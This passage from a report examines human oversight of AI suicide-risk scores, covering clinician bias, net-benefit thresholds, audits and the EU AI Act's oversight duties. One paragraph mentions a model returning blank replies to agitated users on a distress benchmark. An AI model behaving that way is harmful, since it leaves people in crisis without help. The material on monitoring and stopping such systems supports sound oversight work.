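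Even immediate feedback may not be enough. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned whether each patient had recovered immediately after making their decision.

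They still gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. Because they treated fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, they saw fewer of them recover, so the results of their own decisions seemed to confirm the labels. Clinicians who rely on a mistaken suicide risk score would have even less chance of noticing the error, because they may never learn what happened to the patient.

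How an AI words its advice can affect whether people adopt its bias. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and members of the public read about mental health emergencies and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without advice, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged features of the situation, they kept to their original, unbiased choices. This is a good reason for a risk tool to show staff the facts behind a score rather than recommend an action.

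Reviewers also tend to trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI about how to assess and prioritise patients. The participants trusted the advice more when it matched their first impression, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it didn't. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* found a similar effect among 28 pathology experts, who held to their mistaken estimates more firmly when an AI repeated the mistake. If a reviewer and an AI both think a calm patient is safe, the reviewer may become more confident even though the patient is no safer.

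A hospital can protect a reviewer's independence by having them record their own view before they see the AI's. The reviewer may then cling to that view, but a fixed rule can combine the two views instead of the reviewer, as in the Vanderbilt study. The only exception would be when the reviewer can name a decisive fact that the AI didn't take into account.

### How many false alarms is one case worth?

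A hospital that uses a risk score has to decide how high the score must be before staff act on it. Data can show how many suicide attempts each cut-off would correctly predict and how many false alarms it would raise, but the hospital has to make a value judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one person who would otherwise attempt suicide.

A measure called net benefit makes this judgement explicit. The hospital first chooses t, the lowest risk at which it would want to act. If it would act on a risk of 1 percent but nothing lower, it accepts up to 99 false alarms for each correct warning. For n patients, TP is the number of correct flags and FP the number of false alarms:

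net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The second part of the formula converts false alarms into the number of correct flags they cancel out. When t is 1 percent, t/(1 − t) is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

For example, about 170 of every 100,000 visits that Wilimitis and colleagues studied were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. Vanderbilt sorted patients' answers into four colours, from green for no reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour to red for suicidal intent or recent suicidal behaviour. A narrow rule would flag only the red patients, while a broad one would also flag yellow and orange.

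| Rule | Correct flags per 100,000 visits | False alarms | Net benefit per 100,000 at t = 1% | Net benefit per 100,000 at t = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: red only | 91 | 2,300 | 68 | 44 |
| Broad: yellow, orange and red | 118 | 4,390 | 74 | 28 |

At a t of 1 percent, the broad rule's 4,390 false alarms cancel out 44 of its 118 correct flags, leaving 74, which makes it better than the narrow rule. At 2 percent, each false alarm counts about twice as much, and the narrow rule is better. The broad rule finds 27 more attempts but raises nearly 80 extra false alarms for each, so the choice depends on whether the hospital thinks that is too many. At 5 percent, both rules have a negative net benefit, and the hospital would do better to flag nobody.

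As with PPV, the right t depends on what happens to the people flagged. Clinicians can describe how much an unnecessary assessment upsets people, and patients who have been through one can probably describe it better. Neither group has special expertise in deciding how many unnecessary assessments are worth accepting to prevent one attempt.

Hospitals can make this choice without noticing it. Walsh and colleagues set the alerts in their neurology trial to appear at a predicted risk of 2 percent because that figure marked out the highest-risk group in earlier data. If the predictions were accurate, that threshold would mean 49 false alarms for each correct warning. But in the silent test, only about 1 in 271 of the highest-risk predictions came before a suicide attempt, or about 270 false alarms for each correct warning. That many may well be reasonable when the alert only prompts a doctor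 to ask some questions, but it is more than five times what the 2 percent threshold implies.

The number of alerts also affects how staff respond to them. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a 2025 review, found no study of how many alerts staff could handle. It suggests reporting a model's accuracy at a fixed alert rate, such as one patient in 20.

If each reviewer decides separately, patients with the same risk will get different care. Clinicians in the pooled studies of self-harm, for example, differed widely in how readily they rated someone high risk. A hospital can avoid this by setting one cut-off for each kind of response and publishing its reasons.

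### Checking the system instead of the case

A person who can't predict whether one patient will attempt suicide may still be able to tell that a tool is failing. Reviewing a tool involves examining many cases at once and mostly concerns facts that someone can check.

An auditor would start by checking what the tool counts as a suicide attempt. Hospital records have the usual gaps, and Wilimitis and colleagues point out that a diagnostic code for intentional self-harm also doesn't show whether the patient meant to die. A person has to decide whether the codes are close enough to what the hospital wants to prevent.

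The auditor would then look for groups for whom the tool works poorly. On a measure that summarises PPV across cut-offs, Vanderbilt's model scored 0.107 for White patients and 0.024 for others. The gap was smaller for the nurses' questions, which scored 0.036 and 0.024. Only 46 of the 205 attempts within 30 days followed visits by patients who weren't recorded as White, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

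Some failures are obvious to anyone who looks. A person who saw Claude Fable 5 return blank replies to agitated users in DistressBench would know something was wrong, even without knowing the ideal reply. To act on this, that person would need the authority to stop the system and a plan for what users would get instead.

The reviewers also need checking. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at how often reviewers reject an AI's output, why, and how long they take. A high rejection rate isn't necessarily good, as the bail judges showed, so somebody also has to read individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers' training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and that overriding it shouldn't harm their careers.

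A company could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in the ordinary review queue. If it inserted 200 chatbot replies with an incorrect crisis line number and the reviewers caught 60, their sensitivity to this mistake would be 30 percent. This method works when the correct answer is known, but it can't measure whether reviewers would catch a wrong prediction of suicide, because nobody can tell in advance which predictions are wrong.

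Finally, somebody has to answer to the people affected. A patient who gets an unwanted visit because of a risk score should be able to ask why and have a different person review the case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an appeals process by the number of complaints, because people may not know they can complain or may be afraid to.

An AI's advice can make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because following the algorithm gives the judge some protection from blame if things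 go wrong. Doctors may similarly feel protected when they send home a patient with a low risk score and exposed when they override a high one.

Patients value having a clinician involved, but they also want evidence that the AI works. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey experiment in which people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a medical visit if it included a clinician. They were 25 points more likely to choose one if the AI performed as well as a specialist, and about 33 points more likely if it performed better.

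### What a legal duty of oversight achieves

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

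These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A hospital's suicide risk tool could fall under either category, while a general chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system.

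Legally requiring that a person be able to override a prediction doesn't make the person good at it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors can be detected, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Errors in suicide prediction usually can't be detected on the day of the decision, because a wrong prediction looks the same as a right one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) goes further and argues that people given discretion over an algorithm typically depart from it in the wrong cases and can introduce new bias.

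A duty of oversight could therefore do harm if it led a hospital to trust a poor tool because a clinician approves every score. The European Commission's draft guidelines address one version of this problem, in which the reviewer can't in fact overturn the system's output. Adding such a reviewer doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category. But even a clinician who is allowed to overturn a score may have no good reason to do so.

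The duty of human oversight is more useful if overseers watch the system as a whole. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, without really judging any of them, isn't an overseer. It contrasts Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which lets people monitor a system and step in when necessary, with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions and so seems to call for a person in each one. The paper suggests that Article 14's approach may give stronger protection, but acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" for testing whether oversight is effective.

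For a suicide risk tool, a small team could compare predictions with outcomes every few months, look for groups the tool misses, and have the authority to switch it off. Clinicians could still add care for any patient who worried them, since a phone call or a longer conversation does little harm if the worry is mistaken. To withhold care the tool recommended, they would have to write down the specific fact that justified it, so that the team could later check whether such exceptions were right.
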